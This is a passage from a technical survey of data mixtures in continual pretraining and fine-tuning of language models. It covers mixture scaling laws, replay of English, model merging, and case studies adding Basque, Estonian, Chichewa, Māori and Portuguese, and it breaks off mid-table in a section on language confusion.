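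This ratio is three times the 29.8% that Gu and colleagues found for finance, and both teams call their ratio optimal. The two studies used different models, domains and learning rates, and also different rules for choosing the ratio. A 3% rise from a loss of 2.86 is 0.086, which raises perplexity by about 9%, and Que and colleagues do not require the general loss to have stopped rising. A ratio from either study is of little use without the tolerance used to choose it.

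In their other test, Que and colleagues applied the law to scarce data, with only 5 billion tokens of music. The law predicted that the best mixture would be 73.2% music, which meant adding about 1.8 billion general tokens. Of the ten ratios they tried, this one gave the lowest loss on music, 0.7309, compared with 0.7486 at 20%. However, the loss was 0.7391 at 71% and 0.7339 at 75%, and no smooth curve falls by 0.008 and rises again within four percentage points. Chance differences between runs are probably about that large, so any share between roughly 70% and 80% may do equally well.

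The close fit is also weak evidence for this particular formula, because several formulas can fit the same data about equally well and still give different predictions for a model ten times larger. Que and colleagues compared five formulas, and four of them explained between 97.7% and 98.0% of the variation in the domain losses. They chose among these partly by which behaved sensibly, for example by reducing to an established scaling law when the ratio is fixed. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose pretraining mixtures for Olmo 3, likewise found that each method in the field has its own formula and that its developers report a strong fit.

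A new domain normally needs its own set of training runs. Que and colleagues reduced this to about 1% of the usual training compute with a version of the law that needs only the model's initial loss on the new domain and how fast that loss first falls. This version is less accurate: when they fitted it to four domains and applied it to the other two, it explained 86% of the variation in domain loss.

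### Choosing the ratio and the learning rate together

A ratio that is safe at one learning rate may not be safe at another. *Sailor* (2024), which introduces a family of models for South-East Asian languages, found that the loss on English depended mainly on the learning rate and the share of English in the mixture. It used small models to choose the learning rate, then tested randomized mixtures at that rate.

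Wang and colleagues express the connection as a formula. They write the loss as the value it would have had without any change of data, plus a shift:

$$\Delta L = B\left(1-(1+E\,S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

*S* is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, and *B*, *E* and *β* are constants to fit. Doubling the learning rate therefore moves the model away from its old data about as far as doubling the number of steps. Replay reduces this shift, and adding one term for replay was enough for the law to predict the whole loss curve at different replay ratios. The main experiments used models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The law also fitted Llama 3.2 1B, whose pretraining data is unpublished, so Wang and colleagues used a public web corpus instead.

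Xi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Practice of Post-Training on Llama-3 70B*, searched for the ratio and the learning rate together, and judged the combinations by test scores as well as loss. They argue that a low loss can mislead. A run that adds no new language has a low loss because the model already knows the text.

Their aim was to improve the Chinese of Llama 3, and they call the share of text in the added language the additional language mixture ratio (ALMR). They trained the 8-billion-parameter model several times with different ratios and learning rates, for nearly 100 billion tokens each time, and drew contour maps of the loss and of the average test score. They fitted one line through the peaks of the score map and another along the direction in which the loss fell fastest:

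$$\text{ALMR}=116.67\log_{10}\eta+1085.00$$

$$\text{ALMR}=-0.33\log_{10}\eta+29.67$$

With the ratio in per cent and *η* as the learning rate, the lines cross at about 33% Chinese and a learning rate of 10<sup>−9</sup>. Xi and colleagues used these values for their final 8-billion-parameter model, but they did not test whether this point works better than others on the first line. The learning rate is puzzling because Gu and colleagues used one 30,000 times as high. Adam changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so training on 100 billion tokens at this rate could change each parameter by only about 0.0002. Unless the reported rate is a misprint, this training can hardly have changed the model.

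For the 70-billion-parameter model, Xi and colleagues cut the learning rate by another factor of ten and adjusted the ratio, but they do not give its new value. These are the scores before and after continual pretraining:

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (knowledge, in Chinese) | 49.38 | 51.12 | 67.75 | 68.36 |
| LCSTS (Chinese summaries) | 9.64 | 9.76 | 7.19 | 8.97 |
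| MMLU (knowledge, in English) | 66.88 | 66.87 | 79.47 | 79.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.44 | 54.89 | 79.38 | 81.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.22 | 26.83 | 28.05 | 31.23 |

Retention was almost perfect, but the gains in Chinese were small. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved one more of the 164 programming problems. The training mixture also contained mathematics and code, so the larger gains in those subjects at 70 billion parameters may not have come from learning Chinese. Xi and colleagues report only one mixture at that size, so their results cannot show that a ratio chosen on the small model is best for the large one.

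Fine-tuning produced larger differences. After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 15.00 on Chinese summaries, compared with 7.12 for Meta's own chat version. The fine-tuning data included Chinese, so continual pretraining explains only part of the difference. In a smaller experiment at 8 billion parameters, leaving out either the continual pretraining or the Chinese fine-tuning examples lowered the scores on all three Chinese tests.

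### Merging models instead of mixing data

All of these methods fix the ratio before the main run starts. Song and Utiyama (2026), in *OPTIMER*, train a separate model on each dataset and decide afterwards how much of each to use. They start from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model and train one copy on a billion tokens of Japanese, another on a billion tokens of Chinese, and so on. Subtracting the original parameters from each copy gives a list of the changes that the dataset caused, which they call a distribution vector. They then add the vectors to the original model with adjustable weights:

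$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{0}+\alpha_{\text{chat}}\,\tau_{\text{chat}}+\sum_i \alpha_i\,\tau_i$$

Here *θ*<sub>0</sub> is the original parameters, each *τ*<sub>*i*</sub> is a distribution vector, and each *α* is a weight. The chat vector is the difference between Google's instruction-tuned Gemma and its base model, and adding it lets the team skip a round of SFT.

To find the weights, a program builds a merged model, scores it on 100 questions from each of a few chosen tests, and uses the results so far to propose the next set of weights. After 100 trials, the best three candidates go through a longer test. Merging works here because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, so adding one interferes little with the others. Training also moved the parameters along an almost straight path, so halving a vector's weight is much like stopping that training halfway.

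Song and Utiyama compared merging with ordinary mixtures that gave each dataset an equal share. The scores below are averages over 16 benchmarks in English, Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and code, with the eight Japanese ones counted as one:

| Datasets | Equal mixture | Mixture retrained with OptiMer's ratios | OptiMer merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, mathematics | 67.86 | 68.70 | 69.98 |
| Japanese, code | 67.23 | 67.44 | 69.68 |
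| Japanese, Chinese, mathematics | 63.71 | 68.66 | 70.37 |

The biggest gain, 6.7 points, comes mostly from abilities that the three datasets did not target. About four fifths of it comes from HumanEval and TruthfulQA, an English test of resistance to common misconceptions. Compared with the equal mixture, the merge scored about the same on the Japanese tests (72.65 against 72.77), one point higher on Chinese and four points higher on mathematics. OptiMer's advantage was therefore mainly in retaining existing abilities. Equal shares are also an easy baseline to beat. A model trained only on the Japanese data and merged with the chat vector averaged 70.19, higher than two of the three OptiMer merges.

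Song and Utiyama report that the search takes 15 to 35 times less compute than training on a mixture. The 100 trials took 8.6 hours, while one mixture run took 128.9. These figures leave out the training of the separate models, which takes as much compute as one mixture run on the same data. Merging therefore saves compute only if a team would otherwise train on more than one ratio.

The team can also reuse the vectors for a different goal, but abilities the search doesn't measure can be lost. When Song and Utiyama optimized a merge for Chinese alone, it scored 63.60 on the Chinese test, less than a point above the merge optimized for Japanese. But it scored only 1.60 on MBPP, a test of simple programming, while the Japanese merge scored 69.20. The search had no equivalent of the limit on general loss. Song and Utiyama also warn that the separate models may become too different to merge well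 in longer runs, and a billion tokens is short for continual pretraining.

Other researchers merge models only as a way to find a ratio, then train on the mixture as usual. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) assumes that a weighted average of models trained on separate datasets approximates a single model trained on those datasets mixed in the same proportions. *MergeMix* (2026) applied this idea to midtraining. The ratio it found with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned ratio when used to train a 16-billion-parameter model. *$\alpha$Transfer* (2026) reports that the weights used for merging also carry over from small models to larger ones in the same family.

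### Whether small trials predict large runs

Most of the newer work concerns pretraining, but it is relevant to any team that tests ratios on a small scale. One problem is that a small trial repeats less data than the full run. Suppose a team has 2 billion tokens of Basque and plans a run of 20 billion tokens at 40% Basque, which goes through the Basque text four times. A trial one sixteenth as long, also at 40%, uses only a quarter of the text and repeats none of it. The trial will make a high share of Basque look better than it is, because it ends before repetition stops helping.

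*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error with mixtures of web text and a small Wikipedia corpus. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, a trial with one sixteenth of the tokens gave a share of web text that was 85 percentage points away from the best one. The error fell to 10 points when the Wikipedia corpus was also cut to a sixteenth, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would. In the Basque example, a trial corrected this way would use 125 million distinct tokens and go through them four times. The correction made predictions worse for a 30-million-parameter model. At 1.17 billion parameters, two ordinary trials of different lengths were about as accurate as one corrected trial, but used 19% of the full token budget instead of about 6%.

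The other way to save compute is to use a smaller model. Chen and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same mixtures and checked whether the mixtures ranked in the same order at small sizes as at 1 billion parameters. The rank correlation was above 0.89 for models of 15 million parameters or more, but only 0.73 at 1 million, a size that earlier researchers had recommended. They used 30-million-parameter models for Olmo 3. The results support using small models to discard bad mixtures, at least when the target model has about a billion parameters.

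Ranking a few mixtures correctly doesn't reveal the exact best ratio, which can change as the model grows. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models did best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites a mathematical proof that the best ratio of factual to web text can differ considerably between a small model and a large one. However, *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) reports that ratios from a few small runs worked well for much larger models. These findings are compatible if the small-scale ratio is a good starting point but needs correcting for size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes such a correction, in which a law fitted only to small runs gave a mixture for a 700-million-parameter model that beat the mixture best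 suited to a 200-million-parameter model.

A trial model for SFT must already be capable enough to fine-tune, which rules out models of 10 million parameters. *FastMix* (2026) had to limit two older search methods to 64 trial models each when choosing an SFT mixture for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its own method, which adjusts the ratios by gradient descent, found a better mixture and took 2.2 GPU hours, compared with about 116 for the others.

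*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments on small models alone cannot establish whether their results hold for large ones. The studies that fitted laws to continual pretraining used models of at most a few billion parameters, apart from a single check by Que and colleagues at 7 billion, and they mostly judged success by loss. Their base models date from 2024 or earlier, and many newer models have had more pretraining for their size. A team working with such a model can use the laws to narrow the range of ratios, but it should then try two or three on the model itself and test both the new ability and the old ones. Trials shorter than the full run should use proportionally less of the scarce data.

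## Adding a language by continual pretraining

Most of the laws in the previous section predict loss. But a team that adds Basque or Estonian to a model usually wants it to answer questions and write well in that language, and loss predicts both abilities poorly.

### What knowing a language involves

Continual pretraining can affect at least four abilities in a language, and it may improve one while harming another. It directly improves how well the model predicts text. To carry out tasks in the language, such as answering exam questions, the model also has to understand the question, know the answer and give it in the expected form. Researchers usually show a base model this form through a few solved examples in the prompt, so a model that has lost its ability to learn from such examples will do badly however well it understands the language.

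Writing the language well is a separate ability that multiple-choice tests barely measure. Researchers often estimate it with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its word sequences match those in a human translation, but native speakers' judgements are more reliable. Knowledge of the speakers' culture is even harder to measure. Translated tests are little help, because an American exam translated into Māori still covers what American students learn. Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) did not test cultural knowledge in *EstLLM*, their report on adding Estonian to two open models, because they had no established benchmark. Most of the evidence below is therefore about prediction, tasks and writing.

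### The tokenizer problem

A tokenizer built on mostly English text usually keeps a common English word whole but may split a Basque word such as *etxeetan*, "in the houses", into four or five tokens. If a text takes twice as many tokens, processing or generating it takes at least twice as much compute, and only half as much of it fits in the context window. The model must also combine several tokens to get the meaning of most words.

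The usual remedy is to add vocabulary. A team trains a tokenizer on the new language, adds its most useful tokens to the old vocabulary, and gives each one an input embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) and an output embedding. Random starting values would disrupt the model, so teams often start each new token's embeddings at the average of those of the fragments it replaces, then adjust them through further training. In an early example, *Efficiently Adapting Pretrained Language Models To New Languages* (Csaki and colleagues, 2023) adapted an English model to Hungarian and Thai by adding tokens and training on a mixture of English and new-language text. The results were better than those of open models in the two languages, with little loss in English.

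A team that cares about only one language can replace the whole vocabulary. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, did this to turn Qwen3, Alibaba's family of multilingual models, into Portuguese models. They replaced Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,000 tokens, many of them useless for Portuguese, with one of 49,000. This removed about 68% of the embedding parameters and shrank the largest model from 4 billion parameters to 3.7 billion.

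The new embeddings required no training, only a donor model that already used the new tokenizer. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit approximates the donor's embedding of each new token *t* as a weighted sum of its embeddings of a few tokens *s*<sub>*i*</sub> that both vocabularies contain. Applying the same weights to Qwen3's embeddings of those shared tokens gives an embedding for the new one:

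$$e^{\text{donor}}_t\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\,e^{\text{donor}}_{s_i}\quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{\text{Qwen}}_t=\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\,e^{\text{Qwen}}_{s_i}$$

This works to the extent that the two models arrange the shared tokens similarly. Before any further training, the altered models kept much of their ability on exams and reasoning tests but did worse on tests that depend on fluent prediction, so the Portuguese training that followed had to recover some lost ability.

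### Basque with and without English

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, provide the clearest evidence that loss can be misleading. They trained Meta's Llama 2 7B further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, either alone or with 20% English. The model's original pretraining data contained only 0.03% Indonesian and under 0.005% each of Basque and Arabic. They had about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque and similar amounts of the other two, and each run lasted about 10.5 billion tokens. English replaced text in the new language, so the Basque run with English contained a fifth less Basque. They kept the original tokenizer, which already covered all three scripts, to avoid changing two things at once.

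They measured task accuracy with multiple-choice tests written in each language, and they devised a test called Copain to measure in-context learning without any natural language. A Copain prompt contains solved examples such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79". The model has to work out the rule, which here is to choose the largest number, and apply it to a new list. The test has seven rules and 1,050 questions, and picking an item from each list at random would score about 31%.

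| Model and language | Perplexity, with / without English | Tasks before | Tasks, with English | Tasks, without | Copain before | Copain, with English | Copain, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 / 3.58 | 27.4 | 34.1 | 28.9 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 / 2.79 | 29.5 | 42.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 | 47.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 1.73 / 1.82 | 42.3 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
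| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 / 1.48 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 46.0 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 / 2.12 | 32.5 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 / 3.05 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 26.9 | 44.7 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

Training with and without English gave similar perplexities in every row, and each method had the lower one three times. But the models trained with English always did better on the tasks. Without English, Llama 2 7B gained only 1.5 points on the Basque tests, where random guessing would score about 25.6. Its Copain score of 20.1 is well below chance, so it must often have failed to answer with an item from the list.

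Even with English in the mixture, the Copain scores in Arabic and Indonesian are no better than random choice, and the task gains are small. The Basque average of 34.1 depends heavily on a trivia test, where the model's score rose from 29.5 to 44.5. On reading comprehension it scored 28.1, compared with 25.8 for guessing. The 7-billion-parameter experiments show that the mixture matters, but they are weak evidence that late training on Basque makes a model good at Basque.

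Leaving English out of the training data does harm almost immediately. In the 7-billion-parameter Basque run without English, the Copain score fell to nearly zero within the first few steps and then slowly recovered to less than half its original value. In the run with English, it declined slightly over the first 2,000 of the 10,000 steps and then held steady. Task accuracy in the two runs diverged much later. It jumped by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 in the run with English, but never rose substantially in the run without it.

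Elhady and colleagues looked for early damage to performance on the Basque tasks. They measured the perplexity of the answer labels separately for right and wrong answers, since a good model should give wrong answers a much higher perplexity. With English in the training data, the perplexity of wrong answers rose early while that of right answers stayed level. Without English, both perplexities rose sharply in the first few steps and stayed high, with only a small gap between them. This damage did not show in accuracy because both models were still close to guessing.

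The collapse coincided with a large shift in the parameters. After 100 steps, the parameters of the model trained without English had moved seven times as far from their starting point as those of the model trained with English, and after 1,000 steps, 15 times as far. Elhady and colleagues also report that the model trained without English moved further in its first ten steps than the other model did in the entire run. That is hard to reconcile with their learning rate schedule, because the rate was still only about 1% of its peak by the tenth step.

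### Two substitutes for English

If the abrupt change of language causes the damage, a model should need English only at the start. Elhady and colleagues tested this by including English in the first 1,000 steps and then dropping it. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.1 on the Basque tasks and 42.9 on Copain, about the same as with English throughout. Task accuracy was also about the same for the 13-billion-parameter model and in Arabic, though 1.7 points lower in Indonesian. Perplexity was lower in all four cases, probably because English made up only about 2% of the tokens, so the runs contained more text in the new language.

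The other substitute uses no English. Like the Reptile method of Abbes and colleagues, it regularly pulls the parameters most of the way back to their earlier values, here keeping 8% of the change. Elhady and colleagues applied it at every step for Basque and Indonesian and every ten steps for Arabic. The 7-billion-parameter Basque model then scored 34.9 on the tasks and 42.7 on Copain. It solved 5.6% of mathematical word problems in Basque, compared with 9.6% for the model trained with English and 1.9% for the one trained on Basque in the ordinary way.

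This result is puzzling. Keeping 8% of the change at every step is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 0.08, which would lower the peak rate from 10<sup>−4</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. But in a preliminary Basque-only run at 10<sup>−5</sup>, almost the same rate, task accuracy did not rise and Copain fell to 29.4. The two sets of runs must have differed in some other way, so the experiment with early English is safer to rely on.

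Limiting how much the parameters change is not enough by itself. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains low-rank matrices added to them, kept the Copain score at 39.6, but the model reached only 28.0 on the Basque tasks.

The benefit of including English also depends on the base model. Llama 3.1 8B lost less than a point on either measure when it trained without English. It had already scored 42.3 on the Basque tasks before this training, so Basque text was much less of a change for it than for Llama 2. Elhady and colleagues give the same explanation for Gemma 2, but it fits that model less well. Gemma 2 started with nearly the same task score as Llama 3.1, yet it lost 3.4 points on the tasks and 6.6 on Copain when it trained without English.

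### Other languages and code in the mixture

The new language can also be mixed with data other than English. In *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared 36 configurations, combining three base models, three groups of languages and four kinds of data. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and Viking 7B, a model for the Nordic languages. The data was ordinary text or pairs of translated sentences, each with or without code. They tested the models on the languages used in training and on related languages left out of it, such as Cantonese for Chinese and Xhosa for Zulu.

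An earlier study sorted languages by whether training on them improves performance in other languages ("altruistic"), mainly in the language itself ("selfish") or in neither ("stagnant"). Li and colleagues found little trace of this pattern. Accuracy at classifying topics in related languages fell in 10 of 12 runs on supposedly altruistic languages, 7 of 12 on selfish ones and 8 of 12 on stagnant ones. The choice of base model made a clearer difference. For Llama 3.1, the strongest of the three, accuracy in related languages fell in all 12 runs, by 4% to 44% of its starting value. For Llama 2, accuracy rose in 8 of 12, but it had started little better than chance in most of the languages, so a small gain looks large as a percentage.

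Adding code helped more consistently, improving accuracy in related languages in 15 of 18 comparisons and in the trained languages in 14 of 18. Llama 3.1's accuracy in languages with little text was 57% before this training, 52% after training on ordinary text alone and about 62% after training on text and code. These models were originally pretrained partly on code, so the added code may have acted as replay, and it also made the runs longer. Adding code slightly harmed translation into English for Llama 3.1 and slightly improved it for the other two models.

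Compared with training on ordinary text, training on translated sentence pairs made Llama 3.1 better at understanding text but worse at writing it. It classified topics better, but its BLEU score for translation from widely used languages into English fell from 28.0 to 7.5, whereas ordinary text only lowered it to 25.5. Each labelled sentence in the training data came with a labelled translation, and the models learned to continue in another language after finishing a translation. One model correctly translated an English sentence into Chinese, then added a passage in Marathi.

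Each of these runs used only about 100 million tokens, shared among several languages. That is enough to disturb a model but hardly enough to teach it a language. The results are a reason to test related languages after training, but they are weak evidence of how languages affect one another in a run of billions of tokens.

### Recipes for Estonian, Chichewa and Māori

More recent projects start from stronger base models. The table includes the method from *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) for languages with little text, such as Māori and Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi. Each project uses its own tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

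| Language | Base model | Training tokens | Mixture | Average score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 billion of warm-up, then 35.7 billion | 24% Estonian, 27% mathematics, 21% instructions, 19% English, 9% code | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Chichewa | Gemma 3 4B | 433 million, four passes | Equal parts of rewritten Chichewa, text translated into Chichewa, and English | 40.0 | 51.8 |
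| Māori | Gemma 3 4B | 745 million, four passes | The same, with Māori | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| Portuguese | Qwen3 4B, new vocabulary | 50 billion | 60% Portuguese web text, 40% synthetic Portuguese | 57.9 | 59.2 |

Dorkin and colleagues made the change of data gradual, as the Basque experiments would recommend. Only 5% of their warm-up mixture was Estonian, while well over half was English. They also trained a control on the Estonian text alone. These are the results for the base models:

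| Test | Before | Full mixture | Estonian only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and common sense (average of four tests) | 49.0 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| Reading, exams, grammar and declension (average of four) | 59.1 | 70.9 | 60.5 |
| English tests (average of three) | 76.9 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| BLEU, English to Estonian | 13.5 | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| BLEU, Estonian to English | 33.7 | 36.8 | 18.1 |

The model trained only on Estonian learned as much trivia and common sense as the other model and translated better into Estonian, but it did much worse on the second group of tests. Its score for choosing the right form of a noun fell from 58.7 to 48.2 after training on 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian. Dorkin and colleagues had turned this test into multiple-choice questions, so the model had more likely become worse at the format, as Llama 2 did in Basque, than forgotten how Estonian nouns decline.

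However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of English. The full mixture also contained mathematics, code and 7.4 billion tokens of text with questions and answers, and that text alone could have preserved the question format. The full-mixture run also used several times as many tokens as the Estonian-only run.

Human judges found less difference between the models than the benchmarks showed. After post-training, the model from the full mixture averaged 63.9 on Estonian tests, and the Estonian-only model averaged 51.0. But 74 students, nearly all native speakers, had no significant overall preference when they compared answers from models trained each way. The full mixture was significantly better only at following instructions over two turns of conversation. The study had roughly 300 comparisons, so it could have missed a modest difference, but the 13-point gap on tests clearly exaggerates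 how differently the models write.

Dorkin and colleagues gave nearly the same training to Apertus 8B, which had about 40% of its pretraining in languages other than English. Apertus was better at Estonian than Llama before this training, but worse after it. Its score rose from 63.6 to 68.0, still below the Llama model's, and the human judges also preferred the Llama version. Llama had better English scores beforehand, so general ability may matter more than a head start in the language, though two models are too few to establish this.

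A second pass through the Estonian corpus raised the average only from 69.5 to 70.2, and a third raised it to 70.4. In Estonian-only trials, the 8.6-billion-token national corpus gave slightly better results than web collections about twice its size, which contained many poor machine translations.

Dorkin and colleagues finished by adding Meta's chat vector at half strength, much as Song and Utiyama did with Google's. This raised the average Estonian score after post-training from 57.6 to 63.9, although Meta's chat model is poor at Estonian. On a public site where Estonian speakers vote between anonymous answers, the finished model statistically tied with open models of up to a trillion parameters.

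Chichewa has far less text than Estonian, so Zamir and colleagues had to make some. A large language model rewrote Chichewa web pages to remove errors and fill out their content, and a commercial translation system turned rewritten English educational text into Chichewa. They tested the ingredients by adding them one at a time:

| Mixture | Chichewa average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B before training | 39.95 | 65.17 |
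| Raw Chichewa | 48.77 | 64.58 |
| Rewritten Chichewa | 49.44 | 65.24 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 49.60 | 65.37 |
| The same, plus translated text | 51.82 | 65.29 |

Training on raw Chichewa alone produced about three quarters of the total gain. Adding English made almost no difference to either language, unlike with Llama 2 in Basque. Gemma 3 was already a stronger multilingual model, and its training was much gentler. The peak learning rate was a fifth of the one in the Basque experiments, and the Chichewa-only run used only about 600 million tokens. A run this short may end before forgetting becomes serious. Adding translated text helped more than adding English, but it also roughly doubled the amount of Chichewa, so the gain may simply come from having more text.

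The Chichewa scores probably overstate the improvement. Ten of the benchmarks are machine translations, and a model trained on machine-translated Chichewa has an advantage on questions in the same style. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2 to 48.5 on a machine-translated test of school science, but only from 50.8 to 55.3 on a professionally translated test of general knowledge. Translated English text also contains little about life in Malawi, so this recipe probably won't improve cultural knowledge much.

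A model can get worse in other areas even when its English scores are stable. After SFT, the Chichewa model was worse in many other languages, and it scored 42 on ToxiGen, an English test concerning toxic language, compared with 81 for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma. Zamir and colleagues recovered most of both losses by merging the two models, weighting the changes from the Chichewa training by 0.6 and those from Google's instruction tuning by 0.4. The merged model scored 78 on ToxiGen and kept nearly all of the gains in Chichewa.

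They consider continual pretraining infeasible for languages with less than about 5 million words of available text. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, they trained a separate system to translate questions into English for an existing model. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on a knowledge test by 11 to 15 points compared with asking in Inuktitut. The method lets speakers use a model without adding their language to it, but any translation errors are passed on to the model.

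### Portuguese without English

Corrêa and colleagues left English out entirely and still improved all three of their Qwen3 models, which seems to contradict the case for including it. They report separate scores for easy and hard Portuguese tests. Models improve on the easy tests early in pretraining but need at least 660 billion tokens to make meaningful progress on the hard ones, which cover exams and reasoning. The scores are normalised so that guessing gives a score close to zero.

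| Size after the vocabulary change | Easy tests, before | After | Hard tests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.4 | 39.9 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 40.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| 3.7 billion | 52.5 | 57.4 | 63.2 | 61.0 |

The averages rose at every size only because scores on the easy tests improved, while all three models got slightly worse on the hard tests. Corrêa and colleagues also pretrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 408 billion tokens, 63% of them Portuguese. It scored 40.3 on the easy tests, about the same as the smallest adapted model, but 1.0 on the hard ones. The adapted models' ability on hard tests therefore came almost entirely from Qwen3's original training, and the Portuguese training could only preserve or reduce it.

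These results fit the Basque and Estonian ones fairly well. Qwen3 had already learned Portuguese from a very large multilingual corpus, so the new text was a modest change of data, as Basque was for Llama 3.1. When the change is modest, a model can avoid a collapse without English in the training data, but it may still get somewhat worse at exam questions. The change of vocabulary could also have caused part of the loss. Corrêa and colleagues did not train a version with English for comparison, so we can't tell whether leaving it out was the better choice. All the scores are for Portuguese, so the effect on English is also unknown.

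A team whose base model barely knows the new language has good reason to include English, at least at the start. The case is weaker for a strong multilingual model, but the precaution takes few tokens. In the Basque experiments, English in the first tenth of the run made up about 2% of the tokens and helped nearly as much as English throughout.

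## What supervised fine-tuning adds and what it only brings out

A base model that has learned a language through continual pretraining still needs SFT before it can hold a conversation in that language. SFT is usually much cheaper than continual pretraining, but whether a team can use SFT alone depends on what the base model can already do.

Unlike CPT, SFT scores only the response tokens. If *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 for a response token and 0 for a prompt token, its loss is

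$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

In supervised fine-tuning, a Basque question with an English answer trains the model to write English, not Basque. Fine-tuning datasets also tend to be smaller than continual pretraining corpora, and some contain well under a million tokens.

Developers describe an SFT mixture by its shares of languages, of tasks such as coding and conversation, and of safety examples, in which the response declines a harmful request. General instructions in the mixture can also serve as replay, as they did in Kotha and Liang's web-browsing test. Developers often measure shares by counting examples rather than tokens, and the two counts can differ greatly. In the 1,000 SFT examples used in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), articles from the how-to site wikiHow make up 20% of the examples but about 53% of the response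 tokens, because they are long. If the loss is an average over tokens, as above, those articles have more influence than all the other examples combined.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and their co-authors used this small dataset to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on the 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Human judges then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

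So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model the many subjects it was asked about. But the experiment doesn't show that more SFT would have added nothing. People also judge answers partly on style, which SFT can teach under the hypothesis.

A more precise version comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with parameters *θ*, they define

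$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

where *P* is a program that has access to the model and len(*P*) is its length in bits. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of extra parameters. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs, which give an upper bound.

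On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored under 30% by default. A program of 4,358 bits raised this to 72.2%. At such short lengths, the best programs were mostly compressed prompts, which change no parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best program scored 67.6% with the pretrained parameters and 1.1% with random ones, so pretraining supplied nearly all of the ability. The program that scored 67.6% was about 5 million bits long. After Olmo 3's full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training data included the training data for GSM8K, which may explain part of this change.

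These results support the hypothesis for mathematics, but the length of a program doesn't measure the work needed to find it. A small set of extra parameters counts as short even if training it took a large dataset. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) object that scores on many tasks keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. On this view, SFT may need very little data to make a model fairly good at mathematics but a great deal to make it excellent.

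Bringing out an ability can require changes deep inside the network, and SFT can also hide an ability. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with the results of linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models still answered such questions badly, and post-training corrected this. When the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers less accurate on average, although the probes still separated the two kinds of text well. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, this decline occurred during SFT.

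### Answering in the right language

A model that understands Japanese may still answer a Japanese question in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call this language confusion and measure it with prompts in 15 languages. An answer passes if every line is in the right language. They fine-tuned the base version of Command R, a model from the company Cohere, in several ways. These are the percentages of answers that passed:

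| Version of the model | Prompt in the same language as the answer | English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|
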